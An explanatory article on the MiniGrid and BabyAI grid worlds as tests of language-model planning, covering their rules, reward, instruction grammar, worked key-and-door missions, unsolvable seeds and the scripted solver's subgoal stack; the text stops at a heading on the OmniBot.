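# BabyAI and MiniGrid as tests of planning and subgoal decomposition in language models

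## What MiniGrid and BabyAI are and what they were built to measure

MiniGrid is a free software library of small two-dimensional worlds in which a simulated agent moves over a grid, opens doors and carries objects. BabyAI is a collection of tasks built on MiniGrid. It adds written instructions, such as "go to the red ball", and a program that checks whether the agent has carried them out. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Québec, wrote both to study how much training an agent needs before it can follow instructions. Other researchers have since used the same worlds to test whether large language models, which can read the instructions from the start, can also plan, for instance by noticing that a locked door needs a key and fetching the key first.

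### The grid and its rules

Each cell is empty or holds one object. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced both systems, lists six types of object: wall, door, key, ball, box and goal square. There are six colours: red, green, blue, purple, yellow and grey. By default, walls are grey and goal squares are green.

The agent stands on one cell, which must be empty or an open doorway, and faces one of four directions. At each step it takes one of seven primitive actions:

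- **turn left** and **turn right** rotate it on the spot;
- **forward** moves it one cell, provided that cell is empty or an open doorway;
- **pick up** takes the object in the cell directly ahead;
- **drop** puts the carried object into the cell directly ahead;
- **toggle** opens or closes a door directly ahead;
- **done** signals that the task is over.

The last of these actions matters little. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) describes it as ending the episode if the task is complete, but the Farama Foundation, which now maintains MiniGrid, marks it as unused in a standard key-and-door task. By default, nothing in the world is random. An action that cannot work, such as picking up from an empty cell, has no effect but still uses a step.

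Much of the difficulty comes from two rules about carrying. The agent can hold only one object at a time, and it can open a locked door only while holding a key of the same colour.

Suppose the agent faces east along a row of cells. A red key lies two cells ahead, a locked red door stands two cells beyond the key, and a blue ball lies three cells beyond the door. The instruction is "pick up the blue ball". The agent goes forward once, picks up the key, goes forward twice, toggles the door and goes forward three times to reach the cell in front of the ball. Now "pick up" does nothing, because the agent still has the key. It can't drop the key ahead of it, since the ball fills that cell, so it has to turn left, drop the key in the free cell there, turn right and pick up the ball. The task takes twelve actions, and the instruction mentions neither the key nor the door.

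The agent also sees only part of the grid, a square of 7 by 7 cells in the direction it is facing, including the cell it stands on. It can't see behind itself or through walls and closed doors. The program encodes each visible cell as three numbers, which give the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent receives these numbers along with its direction and the text of the instruction.

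This view is often enough in a single room, but BabyAI's larger tasks take place in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent must search for an object before it can go to it. BabyAI's own scripted solver takes about 5 steps on average to reach a named object in one room and about 57 in the maze, partly because the distances are longer and partly because it has to look around.

### What the reward counts

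MiniGrid gives the agent one reward, at the end of an episode. Failure earns 0. Success within the step limit earns

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit).

An agent that succeeds after 40 of 100 permitted steps therefore receives 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. One that succeeds on the last permitted step receives 0.1. Until version 2.2.0, in March 2023, the library's documentation wrongly gave the reward for success as a flat 1, according to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*.

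The formula rewards an agent for finishing early relative to the step limit. It gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that fetches the right key, unlocks the right door and runs out of steps one cell short of the ball gets the same 0 as an agent that spun in circles. It also doesn't compare the agent's route with the shortest one. Because the limit varies with grid size and instruction length, a score of 0.64 can mean a nearly perfect route on one task and a lot of wandering on another.

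Mean rewards are even harder to interpret. A mean of 0.5 could come from an agent that finishes every task using 56% of the allowed steps, or from one that finishes about half the tasks almost immediately and fails the rest. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and their co-authors used the reward to train agents but reported the success rate, the share of tasks the agent finished within the step limit.

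### Counting lessons: the results of 2018 to 2020

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues created BabyAI because they wanted people to be able to train an agent themselves, by showing it what to do and correcting it. A person can give only so many lessons, so this kind of training is practical only if the agent doesn't need too many.

The BabyAI team needed a large supply of tasks. A mission is one instruction and one starting grid layout. A level generates missions of one kind, and a seed is the number that determines which one it generates. BabyAI has 19 levels, from GoToObj, a room with a single object, to BossLevel, which combines every skill the other levels require. The instructions use Baby Language, a small formal subset of English. A hand-written bot stood in for a human teacher.

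The learner was a neural network built from a few standard parts, with a memory for what it had seen earlier. It was trained either by imitation learning, in which it copied demonstrations by the scripted solver, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tried missions itself and learned only from the reward. The team called a level solved once the network succeeded on at least 99% of missions, and defined sample efficiency as the smallest number of demonstrations or practice episodes needed to reach that rate. For demonstrations, they estimated this number by training on data sets of many sizes and fitting a curve to the results. For practice episodes, they repeated the training ten times on each level and counted how many episodes each run took. Both methods leave some uncertainty, so the figures are ranges.

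| Level | Task | Demonstrations needed (thousands) | Practice episodes needed (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes, one room | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among mixed objects, one room | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Reach a named object, one room | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object that the instruction may describe by its position, one room | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
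| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another, one room | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Reach a named object, nine-room maze | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

GoTo only requires walking up to an object, yet the network needed between 341,000 and 409,000 demonstrations to learn it. On BossLevel, it reached only 77% after a million demonstrations. The team concluded that the number of demonstrations would have to fall by at least a factor of 1,000 before a real person could do the teaching, which for GoTo would mean a few hundred demonstrations.

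They also tried two ways to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. One was to choose new demonstrations from missions the network had just failed, which cut the number for GoToRedBallGrey to under 2,000. The other was to train on an easier level first. Starting with GoToLocal lowered the number for GoTo to between 183,000 and 216,000, but starting with GoToObjMaze, which has the maze but only one object, raised it to between 444,000 and 602,000. The team found this counter-intuitive and did not explain it in detail.

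Two years later, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) showed in *BabyAI 1.1* how much the earlier results had depended on the network being trained. They removed a step that discarded detail from the visual input, added shortcut connections between layers, and let the network learn its own representation of each object type and colour instead of using the raw numbers. With these fairly small changes and the same million demonstrations, success on BossLevel rose from 77% to 90.4%. Reinforcement learning needed up to three times fewer episodes.

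Success fell on one level, GoToImpUnlock, from 87.2% to 84.0%. In this level, the agent must unlock a door that the instruction never mentions. The newer figures come from a single training run per level and 512 test missions, so a three-point drop could be noise, but the gain on BossLevel is much too large for that. Sample efficiency depends on both the level and the learner, so it cannot measure the difficulty of the level alone.

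### The library since then

MiniGrid had been in use for years before Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues gave it a paper of its own, *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023), which also describes a three-dimensional sister library. They had written the software mainly for graduate students and wanted it to be easy to install, modify and view from above, with worlds ranging from trivial to fairly hard. They kept its dependencies to a minimum so that less could break. The code that lays out a new world can be very short, and in one of their case studies it took 26 lines.

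They name two drawbacks of this simplicity. The small set of building functions limits the kinds of world a user can make, and Python is slower than the languages used for commercial game engines. Neither matters much when testing a language model, which usually takes far longer to respond than the simulator does.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains many of the standard reinforcement learning libraries, lists MiniGrid among its mature projects. The foundation's *Team* page lists Bolun Dai of New York University, a co-author of the 2023 paper, as MiniGrid's project manager. Marek Wydmuch, who manages another of the foundation's projects, did much of the work on version 3.1.0, released in May 2026. The foundation released version 3.2.0 in October 2026 for Python 3.11 and later on Linux and macOS.

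The MiniGrid library has included BabyAI's levels since November 2022 and its scripted solver since January 2024, so BabyAI no longer needs a separate installation. The *Minigrid* page in the documentation for EnvPool, a tool for running many simulations at once, lists 81 MiniGrid environments and 96 BabyAI environments in version 3.0.0. Each environment is one named configuration that a user can load.

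Scores from studies that used different versions may not be comparable, because some bug fixes changed the tasks. Before version 2.2.0, a key-and-door world with "6x6" in its name was 5 by 5. Another world did not always correctly detect whether the agent had arrived next to its target, and some mazes were impossible to finish because a ball could land on top of a box the agent needed.

### Planning and subgoals

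Planning in these worlds means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the starting layout to the goal before carrying it out. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025), a text benchmark built on BabyAI, tests this directly. The model reads a description of the grid and a goal, then writes the full list of primitive actions, and a program runs the list to see where the agent ends up. For the key, door and ball above, a correct answer is the list of twelve actions.

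A subgoal is an intermediate step that takes one or more primitive actions, such as going next to a key or opening a door. Malek and his co-authors take the idea from Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh's 1999 work on actions that extend over time in reinforcement learning. Subgoal decomposition means turning a mission into an ordered list of subgoals that, when executed, achieves the mission. The same example breaks into seven subgoals: go next to the red key, pick it up, go next to the red door, open it, go next to the blue ball, drop the key, pick up the ball. Other lists can also be correct. For example, the agent could drop the key soon after passing the door.

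A model can have one of these two skills without the other. It might list the right subgoals but walk the agent into a wall, or navigate around every obstacle but fail to account for the agent already carrying an object.

BabyAI's original success rate does not isolate planning or subgoal decomposition. The networks of 2019 and 2020 chose one action at a time from their current observations and memory. A network that has copied several hundred thousand demonstrations may pick up a key because it inferred that a door is locked, or only because picking up the key usually came next in the demonstrations. This hardly mattered to Chevalier-Boisvert and the rest of the BabyAI team, who wanted to know how much training the behaviour required.

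### When the learner arrives already trained

With pretrained language models, how much teaching a model needs became a less pressing question than whether it can plan. *PlanBench* (2022), which uses different puzzles from BabyAI's, describes itself as the first benchmark designed to test the planning abilities, "if any", of language models. It objected that people were drawing conclusions about planning from success on tests of arithmetic and common sense, which it said require only shallow reasoning.

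Chevalier-Boisvert and the BabyAI team counted the demonstrations needed to reach a 99% success rate. Malek and colleagues instead measure how often language models succeed with no demonstrations. Their models receive the rules of the world and one mission in a single prompt.

Missions are also hard for a language model for different reasons than for a network trained from scratch. The network has to learn what "red" refers to and what a key is for, and some of those hundreds of thousands of demonstrations must have gone into that. A language model already has most of this knowledge, and a prompt can supply the rest. More of the remaining difficulty should then lie in planning, which is the main reason to test language models in such a simple world.

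"Without any training" is not a clear-cut condition, though. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on five BabyAI tasks. With the standard agent program of BALROG, a suite of games for testing language models, the model completed none of the PutNext missions, in which the agent must put one object next to another. They then split the job between two copies of the model, one to describe the scene and one to choose the action, and had a language model repeatedly rewrite their prompts based on the results of practice missions. Success on PutNext rose to up to 72.5%.

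The model's weights were unchanged, but the prompt now contained lessons from the practice missions. The first result, 0%, was evidently not the best GPT-OSS-20B could do on the task. Researchers who report that a model had "no training" need to specify whether that applies to the prompt too.

MiniGrid and BabyAI have been public for years, so Malek and his co-authors also cannot rule out that the models they tested were pretrained on descriptions of the rules, or even recorded solutions. They consider memorised solutions a limited threat because each seed generates its own layout and a program checks every answer by running it.

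## Building instruction tasks from doors, keys, boxes and balls

BabyAI can generate an enormous number of instructions, but they are of only a few kinds. How hard a mission is to plan depends mostly on the starting layout.

### The grammar and its size

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built Baby Language in four layers. A description identifies an object, a clause states what the agent should do with it, a half-sentence contains one or two clauses, and an instruction contains one or two half-sentences.

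| Layer | Permitted forms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Description, for one type of object | "a" or "the"; one of six colours or none; the object type; one of four locations ("on your left", "on your right", "in front of you", "behind you") or none | 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 |
| Clause | "go to", "pick up", "open" or "put … next to …", with descriptions filled in | 59,360 |
| Half-sentence | one clause, or two joined by "and" | 59,360 + 59,360² ≈ 3.52 × 10⁹ |
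| Instruction | one half-sentence, or two joined by "then" or "after you" | about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ |

Doors, keys, balls and boxes have 70 descriptions each, 280 in all, and 210 of those describe something the agent can carry. "Go to" can be used with all 280, "pick up" with the 210, and "open" with only the 70 for doors. "Put" needs two descriptions, one for the object to carry and one for the object to put it beside, so it has 210 × 280 = 58,800 forms. The total number of clauses is therefore 280 + 210 + 70 + 58,800 = 59,360.

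The last row works the same way. If H is the number of half-sentences, there are H instructions with one half-sentence and 2 × H² with two, because either of two connectors can join the pair.

"Put" therefore accounts for 99% of all clauses, and about 96% of all possible instructions consist of four "put" clauses. The total even includes sentences such as "put the ball next to the ball".

Almost all of this variety comes from the object descriptions. Without them, there are only four kinds of clause, one for each verb. A half-sentence is one clause or two joined by "and", which gives 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 kinds. An instruction is one half-sentence or two joined by "then" or "after you", which gives 20 + 2 × 400 = 820 patterns of verbs and connectors. Some of these are equivalent, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and "A after you B" means the same as "B, then A". Counting equivalent patterns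 once leaves 210.

A language model has already learned the words for colours, objects and locations, so a thousand new instructions mostly repeat the same few patterns. The instructions within a single level vary even less. The template for the GoTo level in Farama Foundation's *Go To* has two articles, six colours and three object types, which makes only 36 instructions, so nearly all the variety in that level comes from its layouts.

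### When an instruction counts as carried out

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues gave the small words in an instruction exact meanings, which BabyAI's checker applies:

- "A" means any match will do. After "go to a red door", the agent may go to any red door on the grid.
- "And" requires both clauses, in either order.
- "Then" requires the first half before the second.
- "After you" reverses the order on the page. For "open the door after you pick up the key", the agent has to pick up the key first.

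Many plans can therefore be correct. If either of two red doors satisfies the instruction, a tester who compared a model's answer with one reference plan would fail the model for choosing the other door, so the only safe way to mark an answer is to run it.

The checker also does not evaluate how the agent completed the instruction. BabyAI deliberately leaves intermediate steps out of its instructions, so an agent may have to find a key or clear a path without being told to.

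### Thirteen competencies, nineteen levels

The team defined 13 competencies, which are skills an agent might need, and chose a set of them for each level. They then wrote a generator meant to produce only missions that an agent with those skills, and no others, could solve. Four of the 19 levels show the range:

| Competency | GoToObj | UnblockPickup | GoToImpUnlock | BossLevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
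| Move around a 6 by 6 room | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ignore grey boxes | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ignore other objects of any colour | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Find the way through a 3 by 3 maze of rooms | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Move objects out of the way | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Unlock a door when the instruction asks for it | | | | ✓ |
| Unlock a door the instruction doesn't mention | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Understand "go to" | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Understand "open" | | | | ✓ |
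| Understand "pick up" | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Understand "put" | | | | ✓ |
| Understand locations such as "behind you" | | | | ✓ |
| Understand sequences of commands | | | | ✓ |

GoToObj has no tick for "go to" because its room contains only one object, so the agent can succeed without reading the instruction. The same is true of GoToRedBallGrey and GoToRedBall, where the target is always the red ball, and of GoToObjMaze, where the maze contains only one object. A high score on these four levels is therefore not evidence that a model understood its instructions.

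At the other end is BossLevel, whose instruction can be any sentence of the grammar, according to Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments*. This makes it a good test of overall ability, but failures are hard to diagnose because a weakness in any of 13 skills could be the cause.

Pairs of levels are more useful for diagnosis. UnblockPickup requires everything Pickup does plus moving objects out of the way. GoToImpUnlock extends GoTo with locked doors that the instructions don't mention, and BossLevel does the same for SynthSeq, a level that combines all the other skills. If a model does well on the simpler level of a pair and badly on the harder one, it probably lacks the added skill, though the layouts also change and the harder level's missions may take more steps.

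Level descriptions can be wrong, so it helps to look at a few generated missions before relying on them. *ICLR19 Levels*, the BabyAI project's own list, describes GoToLocal as a room with "no distractors", the same words it uses for GoToObj, but the competency table says the agent must ignore objects of every kind in GoToLocal. In the MiniGrid documentation, the sample code for GoTo loads a version of GoToObjMaze, which has no distractors, so anyone who copied it would be running a much easier test than they thought.

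### One mission in full

In one example task, the instruction is "pick up the red ball" and a locked blue door separates two small rooms. Positions are pairs (x, y), with (0, 0) in the top left corner, as in the text descriptions that Malek and colleagues give their models. The x value increases eastward and the y value increases *southward*.

```
      0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
  0   # # # # # # # # #
  1   # A . . # . . . #
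  2   # . . . D . B . #
  3   # K . . # . . . #
  4   # # # # # # # # #
```

The agent (A) is at (1, 1) and faces east. The blue key (K) is at (1, 3), the door (D) at (4, 2) and the red ball (B) at (6, 2). The shortest plan has 13 primitive actions:

| Step | Action | Agent's cell afterwards | Facing | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn right | (1, 1) | south | nothing |
| 2 | forward | (1, 2) | south | nothing |
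| 3 | pick up | (1, 2) | south | blue key |
| 4 | turn left | (1, 2) | east | blue key |
| 5 | forward | (2, 2) | east | blue key |
| 6 | forward | (3, 2) | east | blue key |
| 7 | toggle (the door opens) | (3, 2) | east | blue key |
| 8 | forward | (4, 2) | east | blue key |
| 9 | forward | (5, 2) | east | blue key |
| 10 | turn right | (5, 2) | south | blue key |
| 11 | drop (the key lands at (5, 3)) | (5, 2) | south | nothing |
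| 12 | turn left | (5, 2) | east | nothing |
| 13 | pick up | (5, 2) | east | red ball |

One easy mistake is to read the coordinates like a school graph, with y increasing upward. The key then seems to lie to the north, so the plan begins with "turn left". This leaves the agent facing the outer wall, where "forward" and "pick up" do nothing, and every later action starts from the wrong place.

The other mistake is to skip steps 10 to 12, so the agent reaches the ball still carrying the key. A model that handles locks correctly can still make this mistake, because it must also track what the agent is carrying several steps after the key is used.

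### Four ways to make it harder

Small changes to this mission show what each kind of difficulty costs. The instruction stays the same throughout.

| Layout | Actions in the plan | Subgoals in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The door is already open | 8 | 2 |
| The door is closed but not locked | 9 | 4 |
| The door is locked (the mission above) | 13 | 7 |
| Locked door, and a grey ball at (2, 2) | 17 | 7 |
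| Locked door, and a grey box at (3, 2), right in front of it | 21 | 10 |

**Closed doors** add little difficulty. The agent only has to toggle the door on its way through, but its plan must include opening a door that the instruction doesn't mention. A maze of nine rooms may have several such doors.

Locked doors that the instruction never mentions add three subgoals here: going to the key, picking it up and putting it down. They add only four actions, because the key happens to be near the route. In a maze, the key could be several rooms away in the wrong direction.

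**Distractors** are objects that have nothing to do with the instruction. They make the right target harder to pick out and take up floor space. The grey ball at (2, 2) forces the agent to walk around it with the key, which adds four actions but no subgoals. The lock also added four actions, so plan length alone doesn't show whether a change tests if the model can determine what to do, as the lock does, or if it can find a way around an obstacle, as the ball does.

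**Blocked doorways** are harder because the agent can carry only one object at a time. The agent must stand at (3, 2) to open the door, so it has to move the box there. Moving the box first and then fetching the key gives a plan of 21 actions. Fetching the key first seems more natural but brings the total to 23, because the agent has to put the key down, move the box and pick the key up again. Both plans work, but they require the model to notice the box before the agent reaches the door.

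If the original mission used "go to the red ball" instead of "pick up the red ball", it would end after step 9, with the key still in the agent's hands. GoToImpUnlock uses only "go to" instructions, so it never tests whether a model puts the key down when it needs to. Of the 19 original levels, only BossLevel can combine a lock that the instruction doesn't mention with an object to pick up.

### Other key-and-door tasks

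MiniGrid also has simpler tasks of this kind that aren't among the 19 levels. KeyInBox belongs to BabyAI, and the others in the table below are MiniGrid's own. The wording of each task's instruction varies little or not at all, and the tasks differ mainly in how much of the plan the instruction reveals.

| Task | Instruction | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal" | the route |
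| LockedRoom | names the key, the room that holds it, the locked door and the goal | the route, including the door of the key's room |
| UnlockPickup | "pick up the [colour] box" | that it needs the key, and must put it down afterwards |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | "pick up the [colour] box" | the same, and that a ball blocks the door |
| KeyCorridor | "pick up the [colour] ball" | the same as UnlockPickup, and which room holds the key |
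| KeyInBox | "open the door" | that it needs a key, and that the key is in a box |

DoorKey is a poor test of subgoal decomposition because its instruction is nearly a list of subgoals. The agent also never has to drop anything, since it can walk onto the final goal square while holding the key. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the task is difficult for classical reinforcement learning because its reward is sparse. An agent that starts with random moves rarely completes the whole sequence. A model that can read the instruction doesn't have this difficulty. The task comes in four sizes, from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16, and the larger ones mostly test longer routes.

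LockedRoom is similar but larger, with six rooms. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four subtasks: open the door of the room with the key, pick up the key, unlock the locked door and reach the goal. The instruction lists the last three.

In UnlockPickup, according to Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, the agent must unlock a door and then pick up a box in another room, but the instruction mentions only the box. The task is like the red-ball mission with a box as the target, and it is the clearest test in the table of whether a model can supply missing steps. The version with a blocked door, from Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup*, adds the problem of already carrying one object when the agent needs to pick up another.

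KeyCorridor hides the key in a different room, and according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* the agent has to explore to find it. Its six versions range from one row of very small rooms to three rows of larger ones. Exploring is a separate skill from planning. A model that receives a list of every object on the grid doesn't have to explore, so for that model KeyCorridor differs from UnlockPickup only in requiring more walking.

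Boxes can restore some of the uncertainty. When the agent toggles a box, its contents replace it. If a box at (1, 3) held the blue key in the red-ball mission, the plan would need one more action, a toggle before the first "pick up". That action is trivial, but the model first has to guess that the key is in the box, unless the tester's description of the grid lists the contents. Farama Foundation's *Key In Box* describes the simplest such task, in which the box is in the agent's own room. At the other extreme, Farama Foundation's *Obstructed Maze Full V1* describes a nine-room maze where the doors are locked, balls block them, boxes hold all the keys, and a blue ball is in one of the four corners.

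An agent can also make a mission impossible to complete by toggling the box it was supposed to pick up, which destroys the box. Most other mistakes in these worlds only delay the agent, because it can pick up dropped objects again.

The Farama Foundation's documentation for UnlockPickup, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor wrongly lists the "drop" and "toggle" actions as unused. The agent has to toggle the door and drop the key in all three tasks. Pasting one of these action lists into a prompt would therefore mislead the model and could affect results.

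### Missions nobody can complete

Malek and colleagues found that three of the 19 levels, Unlock, PutNext and GoToImpUnlock, can produce missions that no agent could complete, although Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues meant every generated mission to be solvable. In the Unlock mission with seed 63, for example, the instruction is "open the green door", but the only green key is in the room behind that door. PutNext doesn't require unlocking anything, so its unsolvable missions must have a different cause.

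The fault seems to have been rare, at least in the 2020 version. The network that Hui and colleagues trained on a million demonstrations completed all 512 test missions on Unlock and 99.6% of those on PutNext. If even 1% of Unlock missions had been unsolvable, the chance of 512 successes in a row would have been about 0.6%. The network's 84.0% on GoToImpUnlock is less informative, because the other 16% could include a fair number of impossible missions or none.

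Even a rare fault can distort the results of a small test. Malek and colleagues ran 20 seeds per level, so one impossible mission lowers the best possible score on that level to 95%. It also lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which would probably have failed that mission anyway.

Malek and colleagues dropped the three levels. Their OmniBot, a version of BabyAI's scripted solver that sees the whole grid, completes every mission in the remaining 16. Dropping the levels is safe, but without GoToImpUnlock, BossLevel is the only level left that requires unlocking a door the instruction doesn't mention. A tester who wants to study this skill would do better to keep GoToImpUnlock and remove its bad seeds.

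A simple check catches keys locked behind their own doors:

1. Start from the agent's cell and mark every cell it could reach, treating locked doors as walls and ignoring all objects that the agent could move.
2. Note the colour of every key in the marked area, including keys inside boxes.
3. Treat locked doors of those colours as open, and mark the cells this adds.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

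If an object the agent needs is still outside the marked area, or a door it must open is still locked, the mission is impossible. In the seed 63 mission, the marked area never reaches the green key, so the green door stays shut. The check's simplifications can only make a mission easier, so it never rejects a solvable one, but it can miss problems with blocked paths.

Running a solver on each remaining mission catches more unsolvable ones. If the solver succeeds, the mission is solvable. If it fails, the mission may still be solvable, and discarding every failure would remove some of the hardest missions. In a small world, an exhaustive search can determine whether a solution exists. The red-ball mission has fewer than 100,000 possible combinations of the agent's position and direction, the positions of the key and ball, and the state of the door, which a computer can search in moments. In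 a nine-room maze, each extra movable object multiplies the number of combinations by the hundreds of cells where it could lie, so a tester may have to inspect the solver's failures by hand.

The alternative is to avoid generating impossible missions. Cooper and Bazzaz, at Northeastern University, generate two-dimensional game levels under constraints that guarantee the player can finish and can't get stuck along the way. Placing objects in the right order can also help. The newer version of MiniGrid's nine-room obstructed maze places all the doors and the balls that block them before the boxes with the keys, so a ball can no longer land on a box the agent needs.

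Whichever method testers use, they should screen the missions before any model attempts them. Otherwise they may be tempted to look for faults only in the missions that a favoured model failed.

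## How BabyAI's scripted solver breaks an instruction into subgoals

The scripted solver that supplied BabyAI's demonstrations can also carry out a language model's plan and fill in the steps the model left out. It starts from a short list of subgoals taken from the instruction and adds to the list whenever something is in the way.

### Six subgoals and a stack

| Subgoal | Result | Primitive actions |
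|---|---|---|
| Open | the door directly ahead is open | toggle |
| Close | the door directly ahead is shut | toggle |
| Pickup | the agent holds the object directly ahead | pick up |
| Drop | the carried object lies in the cell directly ahead | drop |
| GoNextTo | the agent faces a given object or cell | any number of turns and forward moves |
| Explore | new cells come into view | any number, through other subgoals |

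No BabyAI instruction asks for a closed door, but the solver needs the Close subgoal for some "open" instructions. The checker accepts an "open" instruction only when a toggle leaves the door open, so if the door is already open, the agent has to close it and open it again.

The solver keeps its subgoals in a stack, a list in which it works only on the top item. Before each action, it applies the rule for the top subgoal. That rule may produce a primitive action, remove ("pop") a completed subgoal, or add ("push") to the top other subgoals that have to come first. If the rule produces no action, the solver tries again with the subgoal that is now on top.

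An interrupted subgoal stays lower in the stack while the solver works on the ones above it. If the key to a locked door lies behind another closed door, the solver adds opening the second door to the stack, so it needs no special rule for this case.

The first subgoals come straight from the verb of the instruction. All lists here run in the order of execution:

| Instruction | Starting subgoals |
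|---|---|
| "go to the red ball" | GoNextTo ball |
| "pick up the red ball" | GoNextTo ball, Pickup |
| "open the red door" | GoNextTo door, Open |
| "put the ball next to the box" | GoNextTo ball, Pickup, GoNextTo box, Drop |

For an instruction with several clauses, the solver joins these short lists end to end. It also adds a Drop after the Pickup in every "pick up" clause, which has no effect when the mission ends with the pickup.

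### The rules for Open, GoNextTo and Explore

Close, Pickup and Drop each need only their one action. The other three subgoals do most of the work.

When **Open** is on top, the agent is facing a door.

1. If the door is locked and the agent doesn't have the matching key, the solver replaces Open with four subgoals: GoNextTo key, Pickup, GoNextTo door, Open. If the agent is carrying something else, the solver adds steps to put that object down first and collect it again afterwards.
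2. If the door is already open, the solver pushes Close.
3. Otherwise the agent toggles the door. If it has just used a key, the solver normally pushes GoNextTo free cell and Drop, so that the agent can carry something else.

**GoNextTo** has the longest rule, because most obstacles turn up while the agent is walking.

1. If the target is an object that the agent hasn't seen yet, the solver pushes Explore.
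2. If the target is a locked door that the agent needs to open, and the agent is carrying nothing, the solver pushes GoNextTo key and Pickup. The agent then collects the key before walking to the door.
3. If the agent already faces the target, the solver pops GoNextTo.
4. Otherwise the solver looks for a path that avoids every object. If there is none, it looks for a path through objects that the agent could move. If that fails too, it pushes Explore.
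5. The solver then checks the next cell on the path. For a closed door, it pushes Open. For an object in the way, it pushes Pickup, GoNextTo free cell and Drop. If the cell is clear, the agent turns towards it or moves forward.

Malek and colleagues print a subgoal stack that illustrates the last step. The instruction is to pick up a green ball, but another object blocks a doorway on the route. The solver has added Pickup, GoNextTo (20, 12) and Drop above the original subgoals to move the obstacle to a free cell. An agent already carrying an object needs eight extra subgoals instead of three, because it must put its own object down, move the obstacle and then pick its object up again.

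**Explore** never produces an action itself. It chooses somewhere to look.

1. The solver finds the nearest unseen cell that the agent can reach and pushes GoNextTo for that cell.
2. If there is no such cell, it finds the nearest closed door that isn't locked and replaces Explore with GoNextTo door and Open.
3. If there is no such door either, it does the same with the nearest locked door. The rule for GoNextTo then sends the agent to the key.
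4. If no closed doors remain, the solver stops with an error.

After each action, the solver discards any subgoals it added only to look around and decides again what to do, so the agent doesn't keep walking towards an unseen corner after its target comes into view.

### The stack on the red-ball mission

In the red-ball mission, the agent has to pick up a ball that lies behind a locked blue door, and the blue key is in the agent's own room. The agent begins at (1, 1), facing east. It can see the key and the door but not the ball.

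| What happens | Actions | Stack afterwards, next subgoal first | Reason for new subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission starts | none | GoNextTo ball, Pickup | **instruction** |
| The ball is out of sight | none | Explore, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | limited view |
| The agent looks behind itself and sees only wall, so the door is the only way on | turn right | GoNextTo door, Open, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | **layout**: closed door |
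| The door is locked and the agent has no key | none | GoNextTo key, Pickup, GoNextTo door, Open, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | **layout**: lock |
| The agent collects the key | forward, pick up | GoNextTo door, Open, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | |
| The agent reaches the door | turn left, forward, forward | Open, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | |
| The door opens and the agent still holds the key | toggle | GoNextTo free cell, Drop, GoNextTo ball, Pickup | **layout**: lock |
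| The agent puts the key down at (3, 3) | turn right, drop | GoNextTo ball, Pickup | |
| The agent walks through the door to the ball | turn left, forward, forward | Pickup | |
| The agent takes the ball | pick up | empty | |

The agent completes eight subgoals, not counting Explore. Two come from the instruction, two from the closed door and four from the lock. The earlier count for this mission was seven because turning towards a free cell was included in dropping the key, but the solver makes it a separate GoNextTo.

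The solver takes 13 actions, the minimum, but follows a different route from the one given earlier. It puts the key down before going through the doorway, instead of carrying it through and putting it down beside the ball. The total is 13 only because the agent looks behind itself by turning right, which is also the way to the key. Turning left would have added two actions.

### What the solver has that a model lacks

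The level generator builds each instruction as a data structure and then writes it out in English. The solver receives the data structure instead of the sentence, so it can't misinterpret "after you", for example. A language model receives only the sentence, although Baby Language is simple enough that this is probably a small handicap for a recent model.

The solver's hand-written knowledge is a larger advantage. The rules above already include facts that a language model must get from its prompt and remember to apply, such as which key opens a locked door. The solver also has a routine for choosing where to drop objects so that they don't block the agent's way.

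The solver's rules cover only the situations that its programmers thought of. In *Updating bot for compatibility with legacy and Minigrid*, a GitHub discussion, one user describes running the solver once on each of 95 BabyAI tasks, after a few small repairs to the code. It failed on five, none of them among the 19 original levels. One was KeyInBox, where the key is inside a box, and none of the six subgoals opens a box. Three were versions of PutNext in which the agent starts out holding an object. On the first of these, the solver ran out of places to explore and stopped, presumably because it was searching the grid for the object the agent was holding. On the fifth task, UnlockToUnlock, it seemed to loop endlessly.

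The same discussion includes a fix for another fault, in which a solver looking for "a grey object" could choose a wall because walls are grey.

The solver also uses breadth-first search to find routes. Starting from the agent's cell, it marks every neighbouring cell the agent could enter, then the neighbours of those cells, and so on until it reaches the target. The first path it finds crosses as few cells as possible. A computer does this almost instantly and keeps a record of which cells it has tried, whereas a model that answers in text has to work out the route from a list of coordinates.

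The original solver has only the agent's partial view, while a model in a text benchmark may receive the position of every object. Comparing the two directly would make little sense, so Malek and colleagues changed the solver.

### The OmniBot

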